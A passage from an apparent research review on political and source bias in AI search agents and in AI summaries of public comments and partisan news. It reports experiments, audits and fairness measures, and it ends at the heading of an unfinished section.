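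Dai and colleagues conclude that models prefer outlets they identify as left-leaning, rather than left-leaning text. The experiment clearly shows that outlet names affect models' preferences. It provides weaker evidence about text because, as the researchers acknowledge, the political labels describe outlets, and a left-leaning newspaper also publishes plain reports. GPT-4o could identify an article's side 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone, but only 64% of the time from the text alone, when guessing would give 50%. Models may be bad at recognising slant, or many of these short passages may have had little slant to recognise or prefer. Openly partisan opinion pieces might give a different result.

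It is also unclear whether the models respond to an outlet's politics. Expert ratings of American outlets correlate with political leaning, so swapping one outlet's name for another changes both the reputation for accuracy and the politics. A better test would pair left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that have the same expert rating.

Some of Khan and colleagues' other results do suggest that models respond to expertise. When recommending research papers for a seminar, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health, but in only 19% when they were about computer vision. Similarly, models chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. A librarian would probably make similar choices. Khan and colleagues don't take a position on whether source preferences are desirable in general.

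Relying on names creates a weakness, because a model has to recognise which source a name refers to. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given the service's name, but in only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. A model that fails to recognise a real account may also mistake a fake one for a real one. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that, in an audit by NewsGuard, chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites made to look like them.

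Khan and colleagues found that telling the model not to be biased changed little and sometimes strengthened its preference for left-leaning and centrist material. Dai and colleagues tried two versions of this instruction, one of which asked the model to analyse each article's possible political bias before answering. Both versions strengthened the lean to the left in nearly all cases. Perhaps the instruction leads the model to choose outlets it associates with impartial reporting, which would be the ones it already preferred.

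More specific instructions can work. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano choose between sellers on Amazon, it picked the cheapest one 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. This instruction specifies what to look for, so the model doesn't have to work out what an unbiased choice would be, as it does when told "don't be biased".

A developer could instead hide the sources' names from the agent. Dai and colleagues advise against this because names help distinguish established journalism from unverified sources, and without them an agent might cite more misinformation.

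### When a worse item wins

How much a source preference worsens an agent's choices is hard to measure in political news, because people disagree about which article is better. Shopping and travel are easier to study. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers and let them search for suitable items. Each request included requirements, such as that a hotel has a pool and accepts dogs. A separate model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which requirements each search result met. This model agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with one another.

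To score a site, the researchers paired its items with items from other sites that met exactly the same requirements. Since a model may favour certain positions in a list, they rotated each list until every item had appeared in every position, then compared the paired items' results from when each held the same position. An item wins if the agent selects it but not the other. If the agent selects both or neither, they tie.

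A site might win often only because its rivals were unpopular. The researchers therefore used a statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, that gives each site a rating, β (beta), and takes its opponents into account. The average site has a β of 0. The preference score, τ (tau), is the share of comparisons that a site should win against this average site, minus the share it should lose:

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

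ν (nu) controls how common ties are. If β is 0.4 and ν is 2, then e^β is 1.49, the term for ties is 2 × 1.22 = 2.44, and the denominator is 4.93. The site wins 1.49/4.93, or 30%, of its comparisons, loses 1/4.93, or 20%, and ties the rest. Its score is therefore 0.10, which means the agent selects its items 10 percentage points more often than the average site's.

Every model preferred some sites and avoided others. Among the four most common sites in each of the three areas, the median score was +15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. The models largely agreed on which sites to prefer and avoid, but their choices are hard to explain by type of site. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

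Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only the cases where the agent selected just one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, agents chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, they chose it 2% of the time. When the model neither clearly preferred nor clearly avoided either site, they chose it 19% of the time. These figures are medians across models and areas. The agents could evidently tell the better item from the worse one, but a preferred site often outweighed a missing requirement.

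These figures could have another explanation, since items from a preferred site might have clearer descriptions or other advantages that the requirements didn't cover. The researchers therefore swapped the sites' names and addresses between items and left the rest of the text alone. Depending on the model, agents selected the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a preferred site. The effect was smaller for papers (9 to 21 points) and for hotels (3 to 24 points, and not always statistically significant). In a separate test that hid and then restored this information, most of the effect came from the web address.

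Song and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that models learn a shortcut in training. If items from one site are usually better, a model can earn rewards by favouring the site without checking the item. To test this, they invented pairs of shopping sites and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. When one site had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that site 70% to 75% of the time, even when both products met the requirements equally well. When it had the better product in only 20% of the examples, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. With a 50–50 split they showed almost no preference, and similarly balanced training nearly removed an existing preference for Amazon. This shows that training can create a source preference, but not that commercial models acquired theirs this way.

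The other explanation is that models fill in missing information with assumptions about the site. When a request set a price limit and a listing gave no price, some agents chose the preferred site on the grounds that it was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested, but by very different amounts. Tulu-3-8B chose the preferred site 88% of the time without prices and 59% with them. Qwen3.5-27B's rate fell only from 96% to 94%, so missing prices explain little of its preference.

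Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. Telling them that the avoided retailer was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false.

None of these requests involved news, so the 68% figure doesn't measure how often an agent would choose a worse article from a favoured newspaper. The second explanation could well apply to news, because a short excerpt rarely includes how the reporter knows something, and an agent might rely on the outlet's reputation instead. This is more reasonable for news than for hotel listings, because a newspaper's record is some evidence of whether its latest story is true, while a hotel has the same pool whether it's listed on Expedia or Booking.com.

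### What AI search products cite

Experiments with two or three articles leave out the search step, which may narrow the choice further in a finished product. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied 24,069 conversations from a website where people put questions to two AI search models at once and could vote for the better answer. The answers, collected from March to May 2025, contained 366,087 citations, of which 32,865 (9%) were to news outlets. Yang classified the outlets' leanings by who shared them on Twitter, as in the audit with Menczer.

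| Models from | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |

Most news citations went to centrist outlets, and often to very few of them. Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35% of OpenAI's news citations. Of the citations to outlets with a quality rating, about 90% to 96% went to high-quality ones, depending on the company.

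Left-leaning outlets received at least 19 times as many citations as right-leaning ones, which Yang describes as a pronounced liberal bias, but we can't tell how much of this gap comes from the models. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, where each side supplied one article, the split was never more uneven than about 55 to 45. Source preference might matter more when an agent picks five pages out of fifty, but it probably can't explain the whole gap. The rest may come from the search engines behind the models, or from how many outlets of each kind cover the mostly non-political subjects people asked about.

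Users' votes are unlikely to correct the imbalance. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets was statistically significantly related to the votes. Users tended to prefer longer answers. The sample may have been too small to detect a small effect, but a company that improves its product by following users' votes would learn little from them about which news sources to cite.

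Zhang and colleagues compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, mostly trending topics and related questions from July and August 2025. The AI engines gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, compared with 10.3 on the first page of the traditional engines. Grok gave no links in 82% of its answers. Of all the websites in the study, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% appeared in both AI and traditional results.

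These extra sites didn't make the AI engines more credible or more politically neutral, according to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. All eight engines leaned left on average. The credibility comparison is weak because an engine's average depends heavily on how often it links to Wikipedia, which has a middling score and made up about a third of the rated sites in the results. Bing had the best credibility score largely because it often linked to its own site, bing.com, which has a good rating.

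Audits have found political leanings in both directions. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models with web search for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week in May 2025. Compared with Google News, GPT-4o-mini gave more weight to right-leaning outlets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them slightly more weight, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned modestly to the left.

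GPT-4o-mini was also one of the models that cited left-leaning articles more often in Dai and colleagues' experiment. This is compatible with Minici and colleagues' result, because they compared the model with Google News, and earlier audits found that Google's search results lean left. A model can favour left-leaning outlets given an equal choice and still be to the right of Google News. Anyone who claims that an AI search engine leans one way should therefore state what they are comparing it with.

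This audit's clearer result is that Google News showed more variety, with an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The difference between Google News and Gemini wasn't statistically significant.

### Election questions and foreign propaganda

Choosing bad sources could do the most harm when the topic is an election or a war. Before the 2026 midterm elections in the United States, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health and other news topics. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. The 90% figure combines all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't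 show how often the chatbots chose poor sources.

Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors, according to a statement quoted in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). If so, an audit that checks only the reputation of the cited outlets, as most of those above do, will miss many bad answers.

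An answer can also cite a bad source and still be right. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) covers a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, that found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of chatbots' responses to questions about global conflicts. But an answer that debunks a Russian claim may well link to the Russian site that made it.

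NPR and NewsGuard tested whether chatbots accept such claims. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

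The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise of the monastery question. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot as failing only if nothing in its answer challenged the story, and a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine needed just one sound link to pass.

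The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. Overall, they debunked the stories most of the time, but they left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those on Microsoft's Bing debunked fewer than half. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave useful context.

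Some answers show why it is hard to draw the line. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The story came from a fake video bearing the magazine's name. The caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

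NewsGuard sells its source ratings, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need help choosing sources. It also supplied the false stories and the fact-checks used as the reference standard. The result went against its commercial interest, which makes it more believable. But the 30 questions were all in English and about stories NewsGuard had already debunked, so they can't show how chatbots handle a false story on its first day or in another language.

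The results also depend on the model. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports another NewsGuard test from the same summer, in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time.

The sources that a search returns probably matter too. In NPR's test, Claude's answers that failed to debunk a story cited state-aligned sites more often than those that succeeded. With so few questions, this could be chance, or the harder stories may have had less reliable coverage. But it fits the findings of Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

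## Which opinions are lost when AI summarises many people's comments

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) reports that Canada has used AI to summarise a public consultation, and that at least seven US federal agencies say they use it to help analyse comments on proposed rules. An official who reads only the summary won't notice which views are missing.

### Five sentences for 100 comments

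Suppose 100 people comment on a plan to close a high street to cars. Seventy support it, 22 oppose it, and eight ask how disabled residents would reach the pharmacy. An AI agent has to summarise the comments in five sentences. If it divides the sentences in proportion to the number of people, supporters get 3.5, opponents 1.1 and the eight 0.4, which round to four, one and none. The summary would need at least 13 sentences for the eight's share to reach a full sentence.

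Random selection does little better. If the agent picked five comments at random and wrote a sentence about each, it would miss all eight about two times in three. So an opinion held by a small share of the commenters can be left out of the summary even if the agent has no political leaning.

Whether this is unfair depends on the rule for sharing out space. Three rules are common, and they divide the five sentences differently:

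| Rule | Supporters (70) | Opponents (22) | Pharmacy (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space in proportion to numbers, rounded | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal space for each view | 1⅔ | 1⅔ | 1⅔ |
| Every distinct view at least once, the rest to the largest group | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Giving each view space in proportion to its support shows readers how popular it is, but loses rare views. It also requires deciding what to count. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its internet rules, many of them from campaigns in which people submitted the same template. Spangher and colleagues group near-identical comments so that the organisers of such campaigns can't gain space by submitting many copies, but thousands of real people who signed the same text may then count as one.

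Equal space protects the eight, but it gives each of them almost nine times as much room as each supporter, so a reader may think the town is split three ways. *WARP* (2026), a study of summarising a population's opinions, includes a scoring instruction that counts a summary as misleading if it gives a 10% minority the same weight as a 70% majority. Equal space is also easy to exploit, because the supporters can claim two shares by splitting into those who want cleaner air and those who want safer crossings.

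Mentioning every view at least once takes only one sentence away from the supporters here. A five-sentence summary could not do this for 40 distinct views, and someone would have to decide which views were distinct. This approach also hides how many people hold each view unless the summary gives numbers.

The right rule probably depends on what the summary is for. An official gauging support for a plan needs the proportions. In US rulemaking, however, courts interpret the law as requiring agencies to respond to significant comments, even if only one person raises the point. For that purpose, omitting the pharmacy question is worse than misjudging the size of the majority.

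The first two rules agree when the groups are the same size. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), which measures both in summaries of several news articles, gives an example where left, centre and right each supplied a third of the material. The summary drew 11% of its content from the left, 33% from the centre and 56% from the right, so it failed both rules.

Election theory can help check a summary after the agent has written it. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) treats ten selected statements as an elected committee and the contributors as its voters, then calculates how much of the committee can be credited to each voter. The method was tested on a selection that looked unbalanced when people labelled the statements by hand. Two ways of calculating the shares gave some contributors a visibly smaller share, while a third spread the shares almost evenly. Like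 proportional space, this approach wouldn't help the eight, because a group needs about 20 of 100 voters to win one of five seats.

### Sorting comments into views

An agent must sort the comments into views before it can apply any of these rules. Najera, Moon and colleagues tested how consistently models do this in *When Models Disagree* (2026). They gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. Each model stated whether each commenter supported or opposed the rule and named the main argument in a word or two.

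The models correctly identified which side the commenter took in 93% to 96% of the 150 comments that the researchers had labelled. But they grouped the arguments into themes very differently. GPT-5.4 produced an average of 237 themes across five wordings of the prompt, while Mistral Medium produced 137. All four models gave the same side and theme for only 1.4% of the comments. For 78%, they gave the same side but three or four different themes.

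Some of these differences are only in wording, even though the researchers grouped similar labels before comparing them, but others could change what an official learns. For example, a convenience store worker wrote that the rule would force the shop to display perishable food that would then spoil. Gemini labelled the comment "inventory waste", while the other three models labelled it a burden or impact on small businesses. These broader labels are reasonable, but a summary built from them could easily leave out the wasted food.

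Giving the models a list of 17 categories written by nutrition experts raised full agreement to 30%. Even then, the models chose the same category as the researchers for only 41% to 70% of the comments. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppresses disagreement without resolving it. It can also hide arguments the experts didn't foresee.

A model can therefore be highly accurate about who is for and against a plan and still leave out people's other worries. In this experiment's format, the model would have had to record the eight people who asked about the pharmacy as supporters or opponents. Their question would appear in the summary only if the model also listed it as a separate theme.

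### The DeliberationBank experiment

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, asked people whether summaries reflected their own opinions. They put each of ten questions to a separate representative sample of 300 Americans and collected the 3,000 written opinions in a dataset called DeliberationBank. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how people would change tipping.

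Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. For each summary the researchers recruited six new people, 4,500 in total, who first wrote down their own opinion on the question. They then compared the summary with another one and rated it from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- representativeness, or how far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective
- informativeness, or how much useful information it gives
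- neutrality, or whether it presents a balanced view
- policy approval, or whether the rater would want policymakers to use it

Human ratings are expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge instead. Zhu and colleagues gave ready-made models the same opinions and summaries that the human raters saw. The models' ratings never correlated above 0.4 with people's. The best results were about 0.30 to 0.35 for representativeness and policy approval, and 0.37 for informativeness when comparing two summaries. No judge could reach a correlation of 1, because two people with the same opinion may rate the same summary differently. The researchers also trained a small model on 3,600 of the human judgements. On the other 900, its ratings correlated at about 0.48 with people's overall, compared with about 0.20 for the best ready-made model.

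This trained judge scored summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 mini came first with 0.622 and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B last with 0.550. These scores convert to about 4.0 and 3.4 on the original five-point scale, so even the weakest model did passably on average. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked each participant whether most other Americans held a different opinion from theirs. They counted those who answered yes as the minority and everyone else, including people who weren't sure, as the majority.

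Every model represented the minority less well than the majority. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs (roughly 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale) and about 0.02 on AI (roughly 0.2 of a point). The tariff gap is about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

Zhu and colleagues think the gap was larger on tariffs because fewer people placed themselves in the minority on that question, which would fit with a summary of limited length having less room for less common opinions. Two questions aren't enough to confirm this explanation, especially as the tariff question had two sides and the AI question was open-ended. The averages also can't show whether the summaries covered most minority opinions slightly worse or left out a few completely.

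People are often wrong about how common their opinions are, so some of the self-identified minority probably held majority views, and vice versa. These mistakes would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the real one. But the trained judge learned from people's ratings, and people with unpopular opinions may be harder to please. If so, part of the gap could come from harsher rating rather than worse coverage.

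The prompt matters too. It asked for "an overall summary" and didn't mention rare views, so the experiment measured what models do by default.

The evidence that the order of the comments matters is weaker. The study's introduction describes the models as sensitive to order, but its main analyses cover the number of opinions, the topic, the type of question and the size of the model, and don't establish a consistent effect of order. An agency could easily check for one by shuffling its comments and running the summary again.

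### Combining opinions before writing

One proposed fix is to weigh the opinions outside the model that writes the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tests this on film reviews, where critics often disagree. The method has three steps.

First, a model reads each review separately and records whether the critic was positive or negative about each of seven aspects, such as the plot, the pacing and the performances. Next, a formula combines these records. It considers every possible overall verdict ω (omega) on the seven aspects, measures the distance d between that verdict and each critic's record K, and picks the verdict that minimises

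f(d(ω, K₁), d(ω, K₂), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

where f combines the distances into one number. If several verdicts tie, the method averages them. Finally, a model turns each part of the combined verdict into a short statement and joins the statements into a paragraph.

The choice of f determines what happens to a minority opinion. Suppose seven critics praise both the acting and the plot, and three criticise both. Let the distance between a verdict and a critic be the number of aspects on which they conflict. The verdict "both good" has a total distance of 6, because it conflicts with three critics on two aspects each. "Both bad" has a total of 14, and "good acting, bad plot" has a total of 10, because it conflicts with every critic on one aspect.

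If f adds the distances, "both good" wins and the three critics' views are lost, as they would be in a majority vote. If f takes the largest distance to any one critic, the two split verdicts win, with a distance of 1 instead of 2. Averaging those two verdicts gives "mixed" for both the acting and the plot, which shows that the critics disagreed but not that they were seven against three. Aghaebe and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to majority voting, but whether it is one depends on f.

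They compared the method with a prompt that has the model merge all the reviews itself while writing. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on several criteria, including how well they covered the important opinions and how clearly they showed that critics disagree (contrast).

| Model | Coverage, merged while writing | Coverage, combined first | Contrast, merged while writing | Contrast, combined first |
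|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The two Llama models improved greatly, partly because their earlier summaries were often incomplete or broken. The Qwen models hardly changed, and GPT-5 became worse at showing disagreement. The method could therefore help an organisation that has to run a small model on its own computers, but these results give little reason to use it with a strong model.

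An AI judge produced these scores, and Zhu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about such judges. Aghaebe and colleagues also read the summaries for 50 films themselves and saw the same pattern, but they knew what they were looking for and had chosen films on which the methods differed.

Public consultation comments would also be harder to summarise than film reviews. Film critics write about a predictable set of subjects, so seven aspects cover most of what they say. If a council fixed its list in advance as traffic, trade and air quality, the first step would drop the pharmacy question before the formula was applied.

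### Asking for counts first

A simpler fix is to change only the prompt. Psychologists have found that people reason better about "12 out of 100" than about a probability of 12%. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested whether counting also helps models. They prompted the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflects those frequencies.

They tested it on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. In a third of the sets the two sides were equal, and in the rest one side supplied 75% of the texts. One of their measures, SPD, is how much the mix of opinions in the summary's sentences differs from the mix in the source, so a lower score means a more proportional summary. The table shows the average SPD with an instruction to think step by step, and then with the counting instruction added.

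| Model | Reviews | Reviews, with counting | Tweets | Tweets, with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.8 | 30.7 | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.2 | 25.9 | 32.6 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 28.0 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.0 | 28.0 | 38.4 | 33.0 |

Counting cut the score by at most about 14%. Huang and colleagues conclude that it works better in larger models, and it did fail with the smallest Llama, which in one example skipped the counting and went straight to the summary. But GPT-4o barely improved, and the larger Llama's summaries of reviews became slightly less proportional by this measure. Without the instruction to think step by step, the gains were less consistent. By another measure, roughly two-thirds of the tweet summaries were unfair whether or not the model counted.

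Telling the models to "be fair" or that they were "an unbiased person" usually changed little by itself, much as Khan and colleagues found when they told agents not to be biased in choosing news articles. Giving the model the correct counts worked best. This suggests that models use numbers well enough but don't always count correctly, so an agency that knows how many people took each side should put those figures in the prompt.

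Counting only partly protects minority views. The prompt names the categories, so the model can count the pharmacy question only if someone already knows about it. Huang and colleagues also define fairness as proportional representation, so a model that followed their prompt perfectly would still give the eight only 0.4 of a sentence.

### Training models to cover every group

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, changed the summarising model itself. They used two measures of fairness, both based on the probability that a summary covers a given document. A separate model estimates this probability by checking how well the document supports each sentence of the summary.

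The first measure, equal coverage, compares the groups within one summary. Suppose the coverage probability is 0.5 for each supporter's comment, 0.4 for each opponent's and 0.1 for each of the eight. The average over all 100 comments is 0.446. The groups differ from it by 0.054, 0.046 and 0.346, and the mean of these gaps, 0.149, is the summary's score. A summary that covers the groups equally scores 0. Each group counts the same regardless of its size, so neglecting the eight raises the score considerably.

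This measure can contradict Huang and colleagues' idea of fairness. If everyone in a group makes the same point, a comment's coverage is the share of sentences about that point. A summary then scores 0 only when every group has equal space, so a proportional summary counts as unfair. Proportional space counts as fair if every comment makes a different point and each sentence covers only one comment. Two researchers could therefore correctly apply different measures of fairness to the same summary and reach opposite verdicts.

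The second measure, coverage parity, averages the gaps over many summaries before calculating their size. If half the summaries favour positive reviews and half favour negative ones equally strongly, the gaps cancel and the score is 0. The score is higher only when the summaries underrepresent the same group on average.

Li and colleagues train a model by first having it summarise a set of documents. They identify the groups this summary covered most and least, then have the model write two more summaries, each after removing a tenth of the documents. The removed documents all come from the most-covered group for one summary and from the least-covered group for the other. Of the three summaries, the one with the most equal coverage becomes a good example and the one with the least equal coverage a bad example. Training gives more weight to examples that help correct a persistent lean towards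 certain groups.

In three small models, this improved equal coverage by 12% to 21% and coverage parity by 62% to 73% across reviews and tweets. Individual summaries were still nearly as uneven as before, but they underrepresented the same group much less consistently. That is useful to a company whose products are reviewed every day, but less useful to people who take part in a single consultation, because a later summary that leans the other way won't restore their comments.

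Three people also compared 30 pairs of summaries, each pairing one from this method with one from ordinary training on the same kind of preference. They judged the new method's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the other fairer in nine. Their agreement was modest (kappa of 0.40), even though each pair summarised only eight product reviews.

Li and colleagues also found that a prompt for fair coverage could make the writing worse. An AI judge preferred Gemma 2's original summaries to the prompted ones more often than the reverse, by about 43 percentage points for fluency and 51 for factual accuracy. Mistral's summaries got only slightly worse. This was an earlier prompt, not the counting one, but the result shows that quality needs checking whenever a prompt improves fairness.

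Another approach is to choose which comments the model reads. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, sort opinions by sentiment, emotion and topic, then select a small sample with the same mix as the whole. They report broader coverage with fewer tokens. But their simplest version rounds the quota for each category. In a sample of five, a category with 8% of the comments has a quota of 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the program would exclude every comment in it. The method also gives priority to comments that use the main topics' most typical words, which makes comments about unusual subjects even less likely to be selected.

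### Other languages, dialects and tones

There is very little direct evidence on whether summaries leave out more of what people from some cultures or language groups say than others. DeliberationBank's participants all lived in the United States. None of the experiments described here gave a model the same opinions in two languages, or in a dialect and the standard language, and then checked whose points the summary included. Researchers could test this with existing methods by translating half the comments and comparing how well the summary represents the translated and untranslated ones.

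*Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (2020) warned that programs which summarise thousands of posts by selecting a few might not represent posts in dialects such as African American English. Current models usually write new text instead, so a summary could lose the dialect but keep its speakers' arguments.

Two studies show that models push towards standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models were more likely to continue a text in standard American English even when it began in African American English. The effect was strongest with constructions such as "ain't nobody". *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream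 English. A model is presumably more likely to misreport or omit a comment it interprets less accurately, but neither study tested summaries.

Tone may matter as much as dialect, since some people make their case as a policy proposal and others as an angry story. In an example from *When Bigger Isn't Better*, a summary reduced Rudy Giuliani's vivid complaint about the jailing of a defendant to a flat report that he had criticised the judge's decision. The share of neutral content rose from 38% in the articles to 44% in the summary. A calmer tone may be welcome in news summaries, but in a consultation officials may also need to know how strongly people feel.

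Spangher and colleagues found that when models wrote their own comments on proposed US rules, the comments were general and lacked the arguments from lived experience that members of the public make. A model that rarely writes such arguments might also leave them out of summaries, though the researchers did not test this.

Some researchers deliberately remove differences in style. France's Great National Debate of 2019 invited citizens to comment online on taxes, public services, democracy and the environment. In *The GDN-CC Dataset*, Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) split these comments into separate points and had models rewrite each point in the same clear style. They cite evidence that how clearly people write is related to their social and economic status, so a program that handles clear writing better would favour the better-off. A standard program grouped similar opinions more successfully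 after the rewriting.

Rewriting probably helps people whose comments are hard to follow, but it gives the model a great deal of influence. Five political science specialists checked and corrected the rewritten versions of 1,231 contributions, while the full set of 240,000 relied on automatic processing. The specialists agreed more on which passages were proposals than on which were observations, feelings or reasons. Rewriting is therefore perhaps riskier for someone who describes living without a bus route than for someone who asks for one.

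## How AI summaries change partisan news

A summary of a single news article can change the article's tone, emphasis, or stance towards a party, even though there is usually only one author or newsroom to represent and no group of commenters to leave out. Suppose a journalist writes that a governor "gutted" the school budget, quotes two angry headteachers, and mentions in the last paragraph that spending is still higher than five years ago. A summary could replace "gutted" with "reduced", leave out the headteachers, or open with the comparison to five years ago. Each version would be accurate, but each would give a different impression of the governor.

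Early evidence suggested that models' summaries favoured the Democrats. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) used 20,344 articles on five divisive American issues and found this lean in several well-known models, most strongly on gun control and healthcare. A newer study of finished products found that their summaries mostly weaken slant in both directions, though not equally.

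### The summary button in three browsers

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet. They took political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 by 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In early 2026, a program opened each article in each browser and asked for the default summary. All three browsers summarised 13,777 of the articles, which gave 41,331 summaries. The researchers excluded two other right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages.

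To measure accuracy, the researchers had a model check every sentence of each summary against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted the other 14.7%. Edge was the most accurate (88.3% supported), followed by Comet (83.4%) and Chrome (76.6%). The outlet's political leaning made no significant difference to accuracy.

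Most of the errors were small. In a sample of 880 sentences checked by hand, the most common error was attributing a statement to the wrong person, often by merging what two people had said. Only nine sentences were entirely made up, but each was in a different summary, so one in ten of the 90 summaries contained one. The check also covers only what a summary includes, so a summary that left out an article's main accusation could still score 100%.

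Another model, GPT-5.2, rated the slant and emotion of the articles and summaries. The summaries were less slanted than the originals for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, while 94.7% of neutral articles got neutral summaries. The browsers therefore reduced slant far more often than they added it, but most summaries of slanted articles kept the slant. Summaries were less angry than the originals for 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger, and added anger to only 2.3% of those that didn't.

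Summaries reduced the fear in 21.2% of fearful articles but added fear to 11.7% of articles that had none. Shortening a text can have this effect by removing context. For example, an MSNBC article covered a promised government payment to citizens in 20 paragraphs, with quotes from both sides. The summaries opened by stating flatly that the payment would almost certainly not happen.

Part of the measured drop in slant may come from summaries attributing views to the article. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore views that a text only quotes or describes. "The governor has betrayed parents" would count as slant in an article, but "the article argues that the governor has betrayed parents" might not count in the summary, even though readers still learn the author's view.

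Models also tend to label too much text as centrist. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models classify 12,000 articles, divided equally among left, centre and right. Most chose "centre" too often, and the best model matched the articles' labels only 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, which are coarse. In Xia and colleagues' own check, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator on the slant of 80% of texts, but the sample was only 25 articles and their 75 summaries.

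### Favourable and hostile coverage of Republicans

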